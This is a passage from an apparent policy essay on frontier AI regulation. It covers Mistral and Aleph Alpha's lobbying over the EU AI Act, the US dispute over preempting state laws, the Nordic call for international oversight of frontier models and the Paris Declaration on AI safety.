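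France and Germany argued that the proposed rules would hurt home-grown companies. The best known was Mistral, a French start-up that was only seven months old when the paper appeared but was well connected. Cédric O, a co-founder who led its lobbying, had been France's minister for digital affairs. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, Mistral met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after its founding, and President Macron invited its representatives to dinner. The German start-up Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. It insisted in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate only the uses of AI models.

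Jean-Noël Barrot, then France's digital minister, denied that the country had become a spokesman for private interests. He said the government had listened to all sides and followed the general interest, PYMNTS reported. The meetings show that the companies had excellent access, and the German government adopted the position that Aleph Alpha favoured. But this does not prove that lobbying caused the governments' decision, since ministers who wanted a European rival to OpenAI might have reached the same view on their own.

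Critics replied at once. In Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023), Keller and Warso called "mandatory self-regulation" a contradiction in terms and argued that even rich companies avoid the cost of transparency unless the law requires it. They also quoted Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, as saying that Mistral and the large technology companies "do not represent the public interest". The Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding duties for all general-purpose models and additional duties for those with systemic risk.

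The Parliament won on the principle, because the final Act has binding duties in two tiers, backed by fines. But Corporate Europe Observatory regards the result as a victory for the companies. It points out that most of the obligations the Parliament had wanted were gone, and that in early 2024 only GPT-4 was above the compute threshold for the heavier duties. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final text "perfectly manageable for us". Mistral has since trained models above that threshold, and France and Germany have pressed the Commission to raise it.

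This history can support either side. Supporters of national rules can say that a few large countries weakened the protection of everyone, and that full harmonisation then stopped smaller countries from adding more. Supporters of EU rules can answer that without the Act, France would probably have had no binding rules for Mistral, and Mistral's models would have been available in the smaller countries anyway. The argument for EU rules is stronger for open releases, which include many of Mistral's models. The argument for national rules is more persuasive for training runs, because a stricter country could at least have inspected the runs on its own territory.

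### The American dispute over state laws

In the United States, the states acted before the federal government. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Simmons & Simmons, *AI View*, 2025), and Congress has since been debating whether federal law should replace such state laws.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The following month Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a co-sponsor. The sponsors want uniform national standards so that developers do not face different rules in each state, according to their summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte,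 Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The Senate draft takes the same position, while the SAFE AI Act takes the opposite one.

The American arguments are much the same as those in Europe. Companies would rather comply with one rule than with 50, and supporters of state laws don't want to trade protections they already have for weaker federal ones. But several of the world's leading AI companies are based in California, so the state can regulate them where they work, an advantage no EU member state has. France comes closest, with Mistral, and most member states have no frontier developer.

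EU lawmakers could set minimum requirements for large training runs and let member states add inspections or security requirements, while keeping a single EU rule on publishing models. Developers would object that even this much variation raises their costs, and some might train elsewhere as a result. The harm would be limited if the extra requirements applied to data centres, which already have to meet local rules on power, water and building safety.

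### Whether the EU is large enough

If a model crosses borders so easily, even the EU may be too small to regulate it alone. In September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

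The first signatories represented 20 countries, eight of them in the EU, and von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Germany's chancellor signed, but no French leader did. By early November about 30 countries had joined, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). The United States and China were missing at the launch, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026).

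The US government opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation, and President Trump has dismissed the existential risk from AI as a "hoax". Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology policy at the Commission, said the EU would keep seeking an international agreement anyway. She argued that regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on, and she called for closer cooperation among national AI safety bodies (as summarised by Uuk).

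An international institution could verify training runs in places where the EU has no right to inspect data centres, such as Texas or Inner Mongolia, but only if the host countries admitted its inspectors. Without the United States and China, it would miss most of the largest runs, though its members could still benefit from agreeing on testing methods and warning each other about incidents.

France pursued a different kind of agreement, a declaration signed in Paris on 9 November by the leaders of nine countries and nine companies. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but the US government did not take part. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories accept that frontier models "transcend national borders" and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. However, they leave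 it to "competent national authorities" to establish or recognise safety standards.

The developers promised more about systems they control than about published weights. They committed to mechanisms for shutting down models on their own systems, including during training. On open release, they acknowledged that people can remove a model's safeguards and that it is important to address this while keeping the benefits of open-weight development, but they did not promise to withhold or delay any release. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement has no means of enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Neither the Paris text nor the Nordic appeal lets anyone fine a developer, a power the Commission has had since August.
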